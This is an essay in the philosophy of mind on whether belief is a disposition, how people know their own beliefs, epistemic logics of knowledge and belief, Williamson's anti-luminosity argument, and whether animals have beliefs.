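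Price says that if believing is a disposition, the believer is no longer in a privileged position. "He believes that the ice is thin" becomes a generalisation about one individual over a limited period, rather like "my car does about 40 miles to the gallon", and even the believer can support it only by induction. This seems right in one of Price's examples. He lends someone a valuable book, tells himself he is quite sure the borrower will return it, and writes his name and address on the flyleaf before handing it over.

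But Price also believes, on the authority of geologists, that there was once a land bridge where the Straits of Dover now are. He has never acted on this belief. If only actions count as evidence, neither he nor anybody else could find out that he holds it, yet he is certain that he does. He asks whether he might know it by introspection, as the older philosophers thought.

His wider list of tracks makes this less upsetting, because some of them are private. When Price considers the land-bridge attentively, he finds himself assenting to it. He calls this "quite strong evidence" that he believes it, though not conclusive evidence, and says there is something to be said for asking a person what he believes if we want to know. On this account, a believer's word counts for a good deal because he is well placed to know. But it still counts only as evidence, and people don't usually sound as if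 they are giving evidence when they say what they believe.

### "I seem to believe"

Wittgenstein was considering the same idea shortly before Ryle's book appeared. In part II, section x of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he tries out the idea that a belief outlasts the sentence expressing it, "so it is a kind of disposition of the believing person". He objects that he would then have to learn of his own beliefs by listening to himself talk, an objection that applies equally to Ryle.

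If people learned of their beliefs by observing themselves, the signs would sometimes be unclear, and they would need a cautious phrase such as "I seem to believe". People do say "I seem to be talking too much", and McGinn agrees that people learn that kind of thing by observing themselves. But nobody says "I seem to believe it will rain" after noticing that she is carrying an umbrella.

This leaves dispositionalists with a dilemma. If people learn what they believe from their own conduct, as Ryle's account suggests, then "I seem to believe" should be as common as "I seem to be getting forgetful". If they don't, it is hard to explain how they can speak so confidently, and usually so correctly, about a complicated pattern of tendencies, most of which they have never had occasion to show.

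One response is to deny that belief is a disposition, which is often taken to be Wittgenstein's own conclusion. McGinn's reading supports a narrower claim about how people use "I believe". She says that when I say "I believe it's raining", I am making a judgement about the weather, not picking out a person and ascribing a disposition to her. On this reading, "*she* believes it's raining" could still ascribe a disposition, and I could have that disposition too.

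So a dispositionalist can accept McGinn's point. When the skater says "I believe the ice is thin", he is displaying one of his tendencies, just as he is when he shudders, and he needs no evidence before doing either. This explains why we don't say "I seem to believe". Ryle says something similar in *The Concept of Mind*, where knowing what we are about requires no constant monitoring, only a readiness, among other things, to avow it. But displaying one tendency doesn't guarantee having the others, as in the case of the salesman who praised his policy for years.

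Another response is that people can discover some of their dispositions without observing their past conduct, because they can set them off at will. Someone has to put a lump of sugar in water to find out whether it will dissolve, but a skater need only ask herself whether the ice is thin to find out whether she is disposed to say yes. This is in effect Price's view of assent, and it explains why she answers so quickly. But asking herself tests only what she would say, so her confidence that she would also skate warily must come from somewhere else.

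One could also insist that people do sometimes speak in the way Wittgenstein thought they don't. In *Half-Belief*, Price observes that people sometimes say, usually in retrospect, that they only half-believed something. The lender might have said, as he wrote on the flyleaf, that he didn't seem to believe in the borrower as firmly as he had thought. Wittgenstein himself allowed for unusual cases in which a person judges what she believes from her own words. The rarity of "I seem to believe" therefore shows that people don't normally use self-observation to say what they believe, but not that self-observation could never correct them. The best answer to the dilemma is probably that an avowal displays part of a disposition, and that the person who makes it can still learn from her conduct that she lacks the rest.

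### Hacker's case against all three categories

In *Of the Ontology of Belief* (2003), Hacker thinks that dispositionalists and their rivals both make category mistakes. David Hume held in the eighteenth century that believing something is having a certain feeling about it. Hacker replies that a person can believe something for years while hardly ever thinking of it, and that nobody could teach a child the word "believe" by getting her to identify an indefinable feeling.

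Hacker rejects the view, held by many later philosophers, that belief is a mental state. For him, mental states are such things as moods and bouts of concentration, which come in degrees and stop when a person falls asleep. A depressed woman gets some relief from her depression while she sleeps, but she doesn't stop believing that her sister lives in Leeds. She also has countless beliefs at once. If she believes that a book's cover is red, she believes that it is not green, blue or yellow, and Hacker sees no clear way to count these as states.

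He gives ten arguments against the view that belief is a disposition. The most important are these:

- Human dispositions are general traits, such as tactlessness or an irritable temper, and they take time to show. A belief can be about a single train and last for a minute.
- "He stayed at the edge because he is timid" explains what a man did by his character. "He stayed at the edge because he believed the ice was thin" gives his reason for doing it, and he could offer it himself as a justification.
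- If we know that a man is irascible, we know roughly how he will react to an insult. If we know only that he believes it will rain this afternoon, we can't tell whether he will go out or stay in, or what he will do about the deckchairs.
- "I believe that p, but it is not so" is a kind of contradiction, whereas "I tend to behave as if p, but it is not so" is not. In Stalin's Russia it was prudent to behave as if Stalin were a benevolent leader, and people could do so while knowing that he wasn't.

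The complaint about short-lived beliefs is partly about the English word "disposition". Price compares the stickiness of hot sealing wax, which lasts about ten seconds, with a motorist's belief, lasting a second or two, that there is a pool of water on the road ahead. Hacker accepts the wax example but denies that people have such brief dispositions. A dispositionalist can answer that she is using the word as a chemist would. A sprinter on her blocks is disposed, for a couple of seconds, to run at the sound of a gun, even if nobody would call this part of her character.

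Hacker expects this answer, and argues that belief isn't even a tendency to act as if something were true. Foxes act as if protein were nutritious, but it would be absurd to say that they believe it. A man may read trivial gossip, believe it, and forget it before it affects anything he does. These examples count most against Braithwaite's theory, much less against Ryle's or Price's, and least against Schwitzgebel's, in which belief is a cluster of dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. The fox has no tendency to be surprised by a claim that protein is useless. The man would have said the gossip was true if someone had asked him before he forgot it.

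The Russian who praised Stalin out of fear also lacked the private part of the cluster. Suppose he says he has the whole cluster, including a tendency to think, when he is alone, that Stalin is benevolent, and then adds that Stalin is not benevolent. This sounds nearly as odd as Moore's sentences. It could be true, but a man with those tendencies would not be expected to say that Stalin is not benevolent.

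The argument about reasons is harder to answer. Yet Hacker says that someone who believes a thing accepts it, other things being equal, as a reason for thinking, feeling or acting in a certain way if appropriate circumstances arise. A dispositionalist could adopt this almost unchanged, since it describes what the believer would do under certain conditions. It is also very close to what Price took from Ramsey. The remaining disagreement is about whether the belief explains the disposition. Hacker thinks that a person is disposed to treat the thin ice as a reason *because* he believes the ice is thin, while the dispositionalist thinks that his believing it consists in being so disposed.

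### The man who leaves his umbrella at home

Hacker's deckchairs illustrate a difficulty that was already well known. Price credits Braithwaite with noticing that how people act on their beliefs depends on their purposes. In Price's example, a man says he believes that coal gas explodes when it mixes with air. He then smells something odd in his cellar and strikes a match. He may never really have believed it, but he may also have wanted the insurance money, had a heavy cold, or panicked. Two books of 1957, Roderick Chisholm's *Perceiving* and Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*, used this observation to argue against defining belief by behaviour at all.

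Suppose a man looks up at a black sky and leaves his umbrella in the hall. A neighbour might conclude that he doesn't believe it will rain, but each of the following combinations would lead him to do the same thing.

| Does he believe it will rain? | What he wants | What else he believes |
|---|---|---|
| No | To stay dry | The umbrella works |
| Yes | To get wet, after a week of heat | The umbrella works |
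| Yes | To stay dry | The umbrella is broken |
| Yes | To stay dry | A friend is about to collect him by car |

Taking the umbrella would have been no more conclusive, since he might expect a dry day and be returning it to its owner. Trying to define his belief by his behaviour then goes like this:

1. We say that to believe it will rain is to be disposed to take an umbrella. This is wrong about every man in the table who expects rain.
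2. We add conditions. He is disposed to take an umbrella *if he wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella is what he needs*. This fits the table, but we have now used the words "wants" and "believes" in order to define belief.
3. We try to get rid of "wants to stay dry" by defining it as being disposed to take an umbrella *if he believes it will rain*. Now each definition depends on the other, and nobody can apply either of them by watching him.

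Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in the market-place at Uttoxeter as a penance for once disobeying his father. If Johnson had first waited there for a threatened shower to fall, he would have been acting on his expectation of rain, but only someone who knew that he wished to do penance could have recognised this. The same applies to Ryle's gardener, who shows that he expects rain by leaving his watering-can in the shed and keeping his coat handy. These actions are signs of expecting rain only if the gardener wants his seedlings watered and wants to stay dry himself.

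Chisholm considered a different kind of definition, which identifies an expectation by what would satisfy it. On this definition, a man who expects to meet his aunt at the station is in a bodily state that would be satisfied if he met her and upset if he didn't. But he might mistake his aunt for someone else, or a stranger for his aunt, so his satisfaction depends on whom he *believes* he has met.

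This is very damaging to philosophical behaviourism, the programme of translating talk about minds into talk about behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, readers generally thought Ryle was arguing for behaviourism. The objection is less damaging to a dispositionalist who never meant to avoid words for thoughts and feelings, and Ryle's own list includes shuddering, imagining and drawing conclusions. Definitions that depend on one another can also still be useful. We can explain "lock" and "key" together, and in 1972 the American philosopher David Lewis showed how to do something similar for beliefs and desires, defining them all at once by how they jointly lead from what people perceive to what they do.

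Even so, a neighbour who watches the man leave without his umbrella still doesn't know what he believes. She can go on watching. If he steps round the puddles, he probably doesn't want to get wet, and if he accepts a bet on rain, he probably expects it, unless he is a gambler who bets on anything. Each observation eliminates some combinations and leaves others. (Anyone who tries to measure how strongly he believes and desires things meets the same problem in numerical form.)

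It would be quicker to ask him. If he says "It's going to pour, and I can't wait to get soaked", the neighbour can tell his belief apart from his desire, which she couldn't do from his leaving the umbrella. But he also speaks for a purpose. She has to assume that he wants to tell her the truth and believes that his words will convey it, so different combinations of belief and desire could explain his answer, just as they could explain his leaving the umbrella. If her assumption is correct, she learns much more from his answer.

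### People who show nothing

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, made a different argument against behaviourism in "Brains and Behavior" (1963). He imagined a community of "super-Spartans", adults who have trained themselves to suppress every wince and groan. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they think it important to hide it, and if they mention it, they do so in a calm, pleasant voice. Putnam then imagined people who won't even admit to knowing what pain is, and whose children are born with the same outlook, so even the babies don't cry. If such people are possible, being in pain can't be the same as being disposed to behave in a certain way.

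A behaviourist might reply that they *would* groan if they stopped thinking it important not to. But this reply brings their beliefs and desires into the definition of pain, which is the problem Chisholm and Geach had pointed out.

The story is hard to extend to belief because it depends on the super-Spartans acting on their beliefs. They keep silent because they think they ought to. We can try to imagine people who hide all their beliefs instead. One of them believes that the ice is thin and mustn't let anyone find out. If he skates out to the middle, he will probably drown. If he invents an excuse for staying at the edge, his belief still guides where he skates, and a patient observer might notice that he makes excuses whenever the ice thaws. These people would also have to eat without ever showing which things they believe are food and which they believe are poison, so they would soon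 die.

A person can easily hide a single belief, particularly one with as little practical importance as Price's belief in the land-bridge. Ryle's answer to the question of whether all behaviour might be pretence suggests that hiding all of one's beliefs would be different. We understand what a hypocrite is doing, he says, only because we can usually tell when people are *not* pretending, and because we know what further evidence would expose him, such as what he did if his cause required half his fortune. Ryle admits that we often can't get such evidence. So Putnam's point holds for belief in a limited form. A particular belief need never show in actual behaviour, but a creature whose beliefs in general made no difference to its conduct would be very hard to understand, at least if it had to look after itself.

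### A machine with all the answers

Putnam described minds without the behaviour. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block described the behaviour without, in his view, the mind. His target was the idea, which goes back to Alan Turing's test of 1950, that a machine is intelligent if it can keep up a sensible typed conversation. Block's machine works as follows:

1. Its programmers write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies sensibly throughout, perhaps as Block's aunt would have replied. There are only finitely many, because a person can press only so many keys in an hour.
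2. When a judge types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with it, and prints the next line.
3. When the judge types something else, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and prints the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The judge would find the machine as good a conversationalist as the aunt. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

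The machine seems to lack beliefs for much the same reason. When asked about the ice, it prints that the ice is thin, and when asked whether children should play on it, it prints that they shouldn't. But these answers are separate entries in a table, and a programmer could change one without changing the other. A skater who learns that the ice is a foot thick will change his answers to both questions, and to many others, because they all depended on one belief. Nothing in the machine has that role, so a representationalist can readily say that it doesn't believe the ice is thin.

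A dispositionalist would find it harder to say so. The machine has the right verbal dispositions, and Block pointed out that programmers could in principle extend the table to control a robot, which would then skate warily too. Price could reply that the machine feels no doubt or surprise, and that he finds it very hard to conceive of a believer who can't feel them. That may be true, but the lack of feelings doesn't seem to be the machine's main defect. Even if it had feelings, we would hesitate to credit it with beliefs so long as it looked up all its answers one by one.

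The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. If the judge chose from only a thousand possible remarks at each of thirty turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ entries, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that the machine is possible in principle, and that this is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*. He seems to be right, but the size of the table still matters to the question of what behaviour is evidence *for*. Since no table could produce an hour of unrestricted conversation in practice, whatever does produce one must be organised more economically, perhaps with single states that contribute to many different answers.

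### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, the most prominent defender of ascribing beliefs on the basis of behaviour, starts from how we predict behaviour. In "Intentional Systems" (1971) he distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. We can take the physical stance and calculate what its circuits will do, which is too laborious to be practical. We can take the design stance and assume that it works as its designers intended. Or we can take the intentional stance, assume that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and work out its best move. Only the intentional stance is much use to someone playing against a good program.

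Dennett described the method more fully in "True Believers" (1981). We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict in this way, reliably and in great variety, is a believer in the full sense, and that there is nothing more to being one.

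This makes the circle that Chisholm and Geach pointed out much less worrying, because Dennett doesn't try to identify beliefs one at a time. The man with the umbrella has looked at a black sky, so he ought to expect rain, and most people want to stay dry, so we predict that he will take the umbrella. If he doesn't, we look for the smallest change to our assumptions that would explain his behavior, such as supposing that the umbrella is broken, and see whether it improves our predictions about what he does next. Assuming that he is rational rules out most of the stranger combinations of beliefs and desires from the start.

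Critics object that this makes it too easy to be a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that we could already predict this, so we learn nothing by mentioning the lectern's beliefs, whereas we learn a great deal by mentioning people's. He imagines a Martian who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth, and a woman who answers a call from her husband in her kitchen. She says that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Any human listener can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian could predict it too, after an enormous calculation, but if he had no notion of belief, he would be amazed that the listener could do it without that calculation. Dennett takes this to show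 that beliefs are real patterns in what people do, and not merely a convenient way of talking.

Block's machine is the most awkward case for Dennett, since a judge could predict its replies by treating it as a believer. Dennett replied that a table that large can't exist, so it needn't shape our idea of belief, and that anything that could really pass such tests would have an internal organisation worth respecting. This is a reasonable answer to the question of how to recognise believers in the actual world, but it is less satisfying as an account of what believers are, because it concedes that the organisation matters.

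On this view, the interpreter has to make sense of what a person says about herself along with everything else she says and does. Her statements about her own beliefs deserve considerable weight, because a rational agent who has the concept of belief ought to be mostly right about what she believes, just as she ought to be about the furniture in her house. But an interpreter may still reject the salesman's account of his own beliefs if doing so makes better sense of the advice he gave his brother.

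Sometimes two interpretations of a person work equally well. Suppose that on one interpretation a man expects rain and does not much mind it, that on another he half-expects rain and minds it a good deal, and that both predict everything he would ever say or do. Dennett holds that there is then no further fact about which is correct. A representationalist would reply that there may well be such a fact, and that it would be in the man's head.

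## A logic in which one can be wrong about knowing but not about believing

On Dennett's view, a rational agent ought to be mostly right about what she believes. In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, logicians have described agents who are always right about whether they believe something but can be wrong about whether they know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the subject began with G. H. von Wright's work in 1951, and its foundational text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

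Epistemic logicians write Kp for "she knows that p" and Bp for "she believes that p". Hintikka interpreted both in terms of possible situations. Anna believes that the bank is open if it is open in every situation compatible with what she believes, and she knows that it is open if it is open in every situation compatible with what she knows. The actual situation is always compatible with what she knows, so Kp implies p, but it may be incompatible with what she believes.

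### Why no consistent person believes Moore's sentence

Hintikka asked whether anyone could *believe* Moore's sentence. Suppose a man believes "It's raining, and I don't believe that it is", and let p stand for "it's raining".

1. He believes the whole sentence, so he believes each half of it. He believes that it's raining (Bp), and he believes that he doesn't believe it (B¬Bp).
2. Suppose also that belief is self-intimating in the weak sense that Bp implies BBp. Since he believes that it's raining, he then believes that he believes it (BBp).
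3. So he believes that he believes it's raining, and he also believes that he doesn't.
4. A consistent person never believes both a statement and its denial. So a consistent person whose beliefs are self-intimating can't believe Moore's sentence.

Unlike Moore's own explanation, this one covers the man who thinks the sentence without saying it. It also explains why his wife can believe the same thing about him, since believing that it's raining doesn't commit her to any view about what he believes.

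Moore's other example, "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not", requires the converse principle. A woman who believed this would believe that he has not gone out and that she believes he has. These two beliefs are consistent. But if BBp implies Bp, as infallibility requires, then she also believes that he has gone out, which contradicts her belief that he has not.

### Stalnaker's axioms

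In *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker sets out a system that covers both knowledge and belief. He assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, that she knows whatever follows from what she knows, and that when she knows something, she knows that she knows it. He then connects knowledge and belief with five axioms.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
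| Bp → KBp | If she believes p, she knows that she believes it. |
| ¬Bp → K¬Bp | If she doesn't believe p, she knows that she doesn't believe it. |
| Kp → Bp | If she knows p, she believes it. |
| Bp → ¬B¬p | If she believes p, she doesn't also believe that p is false. |
| Bp → BKp | If she believes p, she believes that she knows it. |

The axiom Bp → BKp is plainly wrong about someone who says "I believe Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure", an example from *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (Bjorndahl and Özgün 2016). But Stalnaker uses "belief" to mean subjective certainty, the attitude of someone who feels no doubt. Stokhof restricted his puzzle to firm convictions for a similar reason.

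We can now prove that Anna can be wrong about what she knows. She is certain that the bank is open, but it is shut, so she only thinks she knows that it is open.

1. Anna believes p, and p is false.
2. Since Bp implies BKp, she believes that she knows p.
3. Since Kp implies p, and p is false, she doesn't know p.
4. So she believes that she knows p, and she is wrong.

Stalnaker's axioms imply that she can't be wrong in the same way about what she believes. If she doesn't believe p, she knows that she doesn't (¬Bp → K¬Bp), and therefore believes that she doesn't (B¬Bp). Her beliefs are also consistent (Bp → ¬B¬p), so she can't also believe that she does.

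The same reasoning would also keep Anna from being wrong about what she knows if ¬Kp implied K¬Kp, so that whoever doesn't know something knows that she doesn't. Stalnaker rejects this principle but accepts the corresponding one about lacking belief, and the whole asymmetry comes from that difference. Anna is certain that the bank is open, so she believes that she knows it is. If she also knew that she didn't know this, she would believe that she didn't, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. So if his system included the principle, a consistent agent could never be certain of anything false.

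The simplest way to be wrong about what one knows is to believe that one knows something false, since only truths can be known. But one can also be wrong about knowing something true. Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018), in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, construct a case that satisfies all of Stalnaker's axioms, in which an agent believes something true and mistakenly believes that she knows it.

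In this system, an agent believes p exactly when she doesn't know that she doesn't know p. If she believes p, she believes that she knows it, so she can't consistently know that she doesn't know it. If she doesn't believe p, she knows that she doesn't believe it, and since knowledge requires belief, she can work out that she doesn't know it. Stalnaker can therefore define belief in terms of knowledge, as ¬K¬Kp.

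Klein and colleagues use this definition in a weaker system, in which an agent can know something without knowing that she knows it, and believe something without believing that she believes it. She still can't believe Moore's sentence, "p, and I don't believe p". If she knew it, she would know p and therefore believe p, which would make the sentence false, and she can't know something false. Since she can work out that she doesn't know the sentence, by the definition she doesn't believe it either. Moore's sentence can therefore be unbelievable even when belief is not self-intimating, which weakens the case for self-intimation that Shoemaker and others have drawn from Moore's paradox.

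### What the axioms assume

Stalnaker assumes, without proving it, that an agent knows what she does and doesn't believe. Klein and colleagues show that he could have left out Bp → KBp because it follows from his other axioms, but their derivation relies on ¬Bp → K¬Bp, so it still needs an assumption about introspection. The idea behind these axioms, they explain, is that people have no direct access to whether something is true but have "privileged and immediate access" to their own beliefs. That may be so, but Stokhof's puzzle calls it into question. In *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL*, Gamboa Guzman and Rozier (2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks each step of a proof, to verify central results about the part of the system that deals only with knowledge. Such a check can establish what follows from the axioms, but not whether any real person satisfies them.

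No real person is like Stalnaker's agent, who knows every logical truth, however complicated, and believes everything that follows from her beliefs. She also knows, for every statement, whether she believes it, even if it is about a town she has never heard of. The child with the biscuit tin isn't such an agent, because she lacks the concept of belief. The insurance salesman isn't one either if he never believed that his policy was the best, because such an agent would have known all along that he didn't believe it. For a dispositionalist, ¬Bp → K¬Bp means that whenever a person lacks the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief, she knows that she lacks it. This is a strong assumption, since people misjudge other dispositions of theirs, such as how patient they are.

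One could reply that the axioms describe how a perfectly rational agent would be, not how people are. This is reasonable for consistency, since someone who finds a contradiction in her beliefs has a reason to give something up. It is less clear that the salesman's mistake about himself was a failure of rationality. He may have reasoned well from what he had noticed about himself but not noticed enough.

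Bjorndahl and Özgün complain instead that "know" has to change its meaning from one axiom to another. Suppose that a woman knows something only if the evidence she already has guarantees it. If she has measured her height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch, she knows that she is under 6 feet. In this sense, knowing something seems to imply believing it (Kp → Bp). But she might be certain of something without being certain that her present evidence guarantees it, so Bp → BKp looks false. Suppose instead that she knows something if there is evidence anywhere that would guarantee it. Then Bp → BKp looks more plausible, but Kp → Bp looks false, because evidence she hasn't found needn't make her believe anything.

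They therefore distinguish what an agent knows from what she could come to know. In their revised system, she can't be wrong about whether her present evidence guarantees something, so she can't be wrong about what she knows in this narrow sense. Anna's mistake is to believe she could come to know that the bank is open, which is impossible because it is shut. An agent can then be wrong about what she could come to know, but not about what she believes.

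### A conviction that fades

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that even a careful and attentive person can believe something without being in a position to know that she does. He calls a state "luminous" if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is, so calling belief luminous means calling it self-intimating. His main example is a person who feels freezing at dawn and warms up very slowly until noon, but he intends the argument to cover almost every state of mind, including belief.

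Suppose that Clara is waiting in a restaurant for a friend. At eight o'clock she firmly believes that he will come. Her conviction fades a little every second, and after 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, she no longer believes it. All this time she does nothing but ask herself whether she still believes that he will come. The argument then goes as follows:

1. At the start, Clara believes that he will come.
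2. If belief is luminous, then at every second at which she believes it, she knows that she believes it. (She is already paying full attention, so whatever she is in a position to know about her belief, she knows.)
3. If she knows at one second that she believes it, then she still believes it one second later.
4. So she knows at the start that she believes it, and therefore still believes it after one second. But then she knows *that*, and so still believes it after two seconds. After 1,000 such steps, we have to conclude that she still believes it at the end.
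5. But at the end she doesn't believe it.

Williamson keeps the third step and concludes that belief isn't luminous. The step resembles the claim that losing one hair can't make a man bald, which also sounds right but leads to absurdity when repeated. Williamson therefore needs an independent reason to accept the step. His reason is that knowledge must be safe from error, meaning that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. If Clara's belief is about to lapse, then a second later she will be almost as confident that she has it, but she will be mistaken. Williamson thinks her confidence is therefore too unreliable for her to know now that she has the belief.

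If this is right, the axiom Bp → KBp is false even of someone who attends closely to her own mind. A similar argument about a conviction that slowly grows would count against ¬Bp → K¬Bp. But neither argument shows that Clara is ever wrong about what she believes. Both concern knowledge, and a belief can be justified without being safe from error. The proof that she can't be wrong about her beliefs needs only the weaker premise that whoever lacks a belief believes that she lacks it. Williamson's argument also rules out her knowing what she believes only around the time when her belief lapses, not at eight o'clock, when her conviction is firm.

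### Whether Clara's opinion of herself could lag behind

Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, replies that Williamson assumes what he needs to prove. On the simplest version of the safety requirement, Clara fails to know that she believes her friend will come only if, in some very similar situation, she would falsely think that she believed it. So the argument requires that she could still think she believed it after the belief had ended. If believing something and thinking that one believes it are constitutively tied, as Shoemaker holds, they end together, and there is no such situation. Berker doesn't try to establish that such a tie exists, but he objects that those who think states of mind are luminous usually think so because they accept one, so Williamson can't take for granted that there isn't one.

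Berker contrasts this with judging the temperature outdoors. If someone stopped thinking it was below a certain temperature at the very moment it reached that temperature, it would be a fluke, because her senses are not that precise. If Clara found out about her beliefs by a sort of inner perception, it would be equally lucky for her opinion to end exactly when her belief does. But few defenders of luminosity think we learn about our beliefs this way, and Wittgenstein certainly didn't.

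Williamson has a second version of the safety requirement that allows for such a tie. A second after Clara's belief lapses, she may no longer think that she has it, but she is still *nearly* confident enough to think so. Williamson holds that this prevents her from having known, a second earlier, that she had the belief. Berker finds this too strict. A warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot can be perfectly reliable even if its colour changes gradually. Clara's confidence that she believes something could likewise be reliable even if it fades gradually as the belief does.

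Srinivasan (2013) gives the fullest defence of Williamson in *Are We Luminous?*, relying on the fact that when people believe something in one situation, they are disposed to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who thinks that there are a lot of marbles in a jar of 1,000 would be disposed to think so if there were 999. So even if Clara happened, at exactly the right second, to stop thinking that she believed her friend would come, she could easily have gone on thinking it a little longer. The tie Berker imagines might hold for some possible creature, but Srinivasan asks whether it holds for us.

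Srinivasan supports the requirement about confidence with a story about a woman called Mirra, who sees a row of real barns and, behind it, a row of fake ones. Mirra counts as believing something when she is at least 70 per cent confident of it. She is 70 per cent confident that the first row consists of barns, and 69 per cent confident that the second does. She has no false belief, but it seems odd to say that she *knows* the first row consists of barns when she came so close to believing the same of the fakes. This is persuasive about barns, though Srinivasan allows that someone could accept it there and reject it about one's own mind. She thinks the drawback of doing so is that it treats self-knowledge as quite unlike other knowledge.

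The dispute has continued. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, denies that anyone has yet produced a successful version of Williamson's argument, including Srinivasan. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) applies Berker's strategy directly to belief, and describes two ways in which Clara's confidence that she believes might depend on her confidence that her friend will come:

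- It might work like a switch. She is completely certain that she believes he will come until her confidence that he will come drops below a threshold, and then she is completely certain that she doesn't believe it. There is then no moment at which she is nearly confident of a false statement about her own belief.
- It might work like a dial. She is always exactly as confident that she believes he will come as she is that he will come. She then resembles a device that displays a thermometer's reading, and there seems little point in requiring a margin for error from a device that follows every change.

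Either arrangement would help answer Williamson, but neither is very realistic. If Clara's confidence worked like a dial, when she was only 20 per cent confident that her friend would come, she would also be 20 per cent confident that she *believed* he would come, though she ought to be nearly sure that she didn't. (Srinivasan makes a similar objection to Berker about a man who is 20 per cent confident that a glass is at least half full when it is only a fifth full.) If it worked like a switch, she could never hesitate over whether she still believed he would come. But people who are losing a conviction do hesitate, and sometimes say they don't know what they believe any more.

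They may even be right to hesitate. In Stalnaker's logic, as in Williamson's argument, Clara at every second either believes that her friend will come or does not. After ten minutes she may still be keeping a chair free for him, but she may also have stopped looking up when the door opens and ordered dinner for one. If hers is one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, "I'm not sure whether I still believe it" might be the most accurate thing she could say.

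## Ascribing beliefs to animals, which cannot say what they believe

Clara can tell her friends that she isn't sure what she believes any more, but a dog can't tell anyone what it believes, so we can only infer its beliefs from its behaviour.

Ramsey (1931), in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*, suggested that very little behaviour might be enough for us to ascribe a belief to an animal. In a paper from 1927, he imagined a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We could say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean merely that it avoids them for this reason. More generally, he thought we might call any set of actions a belief that p if they are useful when p is true and not otherwise. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, but if they are harmless, the chicken misses a meal and its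 belief is false, even if it has no concept of being wrong.

The definition is too broad. Under it, Hacker's fox would believe that protein is nutritious, since eating protein benefits the fox only if protein is nutritious. The chicken is a better candidate for having a belief because it learned to avoid the caterpillars and could presumably unlearn this, although learning is not part of the definition. Ramsey set this kind of belief aside to discuss the kind that people express in words.

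Wittgenstein thought that what a creature can believe depends partly on whether it has language. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he grants that a dog believes its master is at the door, and asks whether it can also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. A woman who expects her brother on Thursday can show it on Tuesday by buying extra food or telling the neighbours. It is hard to think of anything a dog could do on Tuesday that would show an expectation about Thursday. If its master came home every third day, it might learn to wait at the door on the right evenings, but that would show what it believed on those evenings, not two days earlier.

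### The dog at the wrong tree

In the early 1970s, Norman Malcolm told a story that Davidson retells in "Rational Animals" (1982). A dog is chasing a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, and it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm held that anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would be right.

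The dog's mistake makes the example persuasive. If the cat had been in the oak, we might have explained the barking by the cat's presence alone. Because it wasn't, we have to mention how things seem to the dog.

Davidson asks what the dog is supposed to believe. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A man who knew that the tree was an oak but not how old it was could tell us so, but nothing the dog does seems to favour one description over the other. Davidson adds that believing something about a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He doesn't think that any one of these is essential, but if the dog has hardly any of them, we have little reason to say that its belief is about a tree.

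The American philosopher Stephen Stich raised the same worry in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979). When a dog digs in the yard, we say that it believes there is a bone there. But it presumably has no idea that bones hold animals up from inside, and might be just as pleased with an imitation that smelled right. If we say "bone", we credit the dog with a distinction it doesn't draw, and no other English word is more accurate. Stich thought that we can comfortably say what a creature believes only if most of its related beliefs are like ours. So we must say either that the dog has beliefs whose content we can't state or that it has none, and both options conflict with common sense.

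It is probably better to accept that we can state a dog's beliefs only roughly. We can find out a lot about how it classifies things, for instance by burying an imitation bone and seeing whether it digs as eagerly as it does for a real one. The result may be a clumsy phrase such as "something good to chew that smells like this", but it is clumsy because English has no word for the dog's category. Hacker's view gives this approach some support. He thinks that only language users can believe a statement, a story or a rumour, but that small children and higher animals can believe that things are so. If he is right, we needn't look for a sentence that the dog accepts, but we still have to say how it takes things to be, which is much harder when it can't correct us.

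### Davidson's argument from language

Davidson doubted that the dog has any beliefs, even ones we can state only roughly. His main argument, which he set out in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and developed in "Rational Animals", runs as follows:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. It has the concept of belief only if it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, so that how it takes things to be may differ from how they are.
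3. It can understand this only if it has a language in which it communicates with others.
4. Dogs have no such language, so they have no beliefs.

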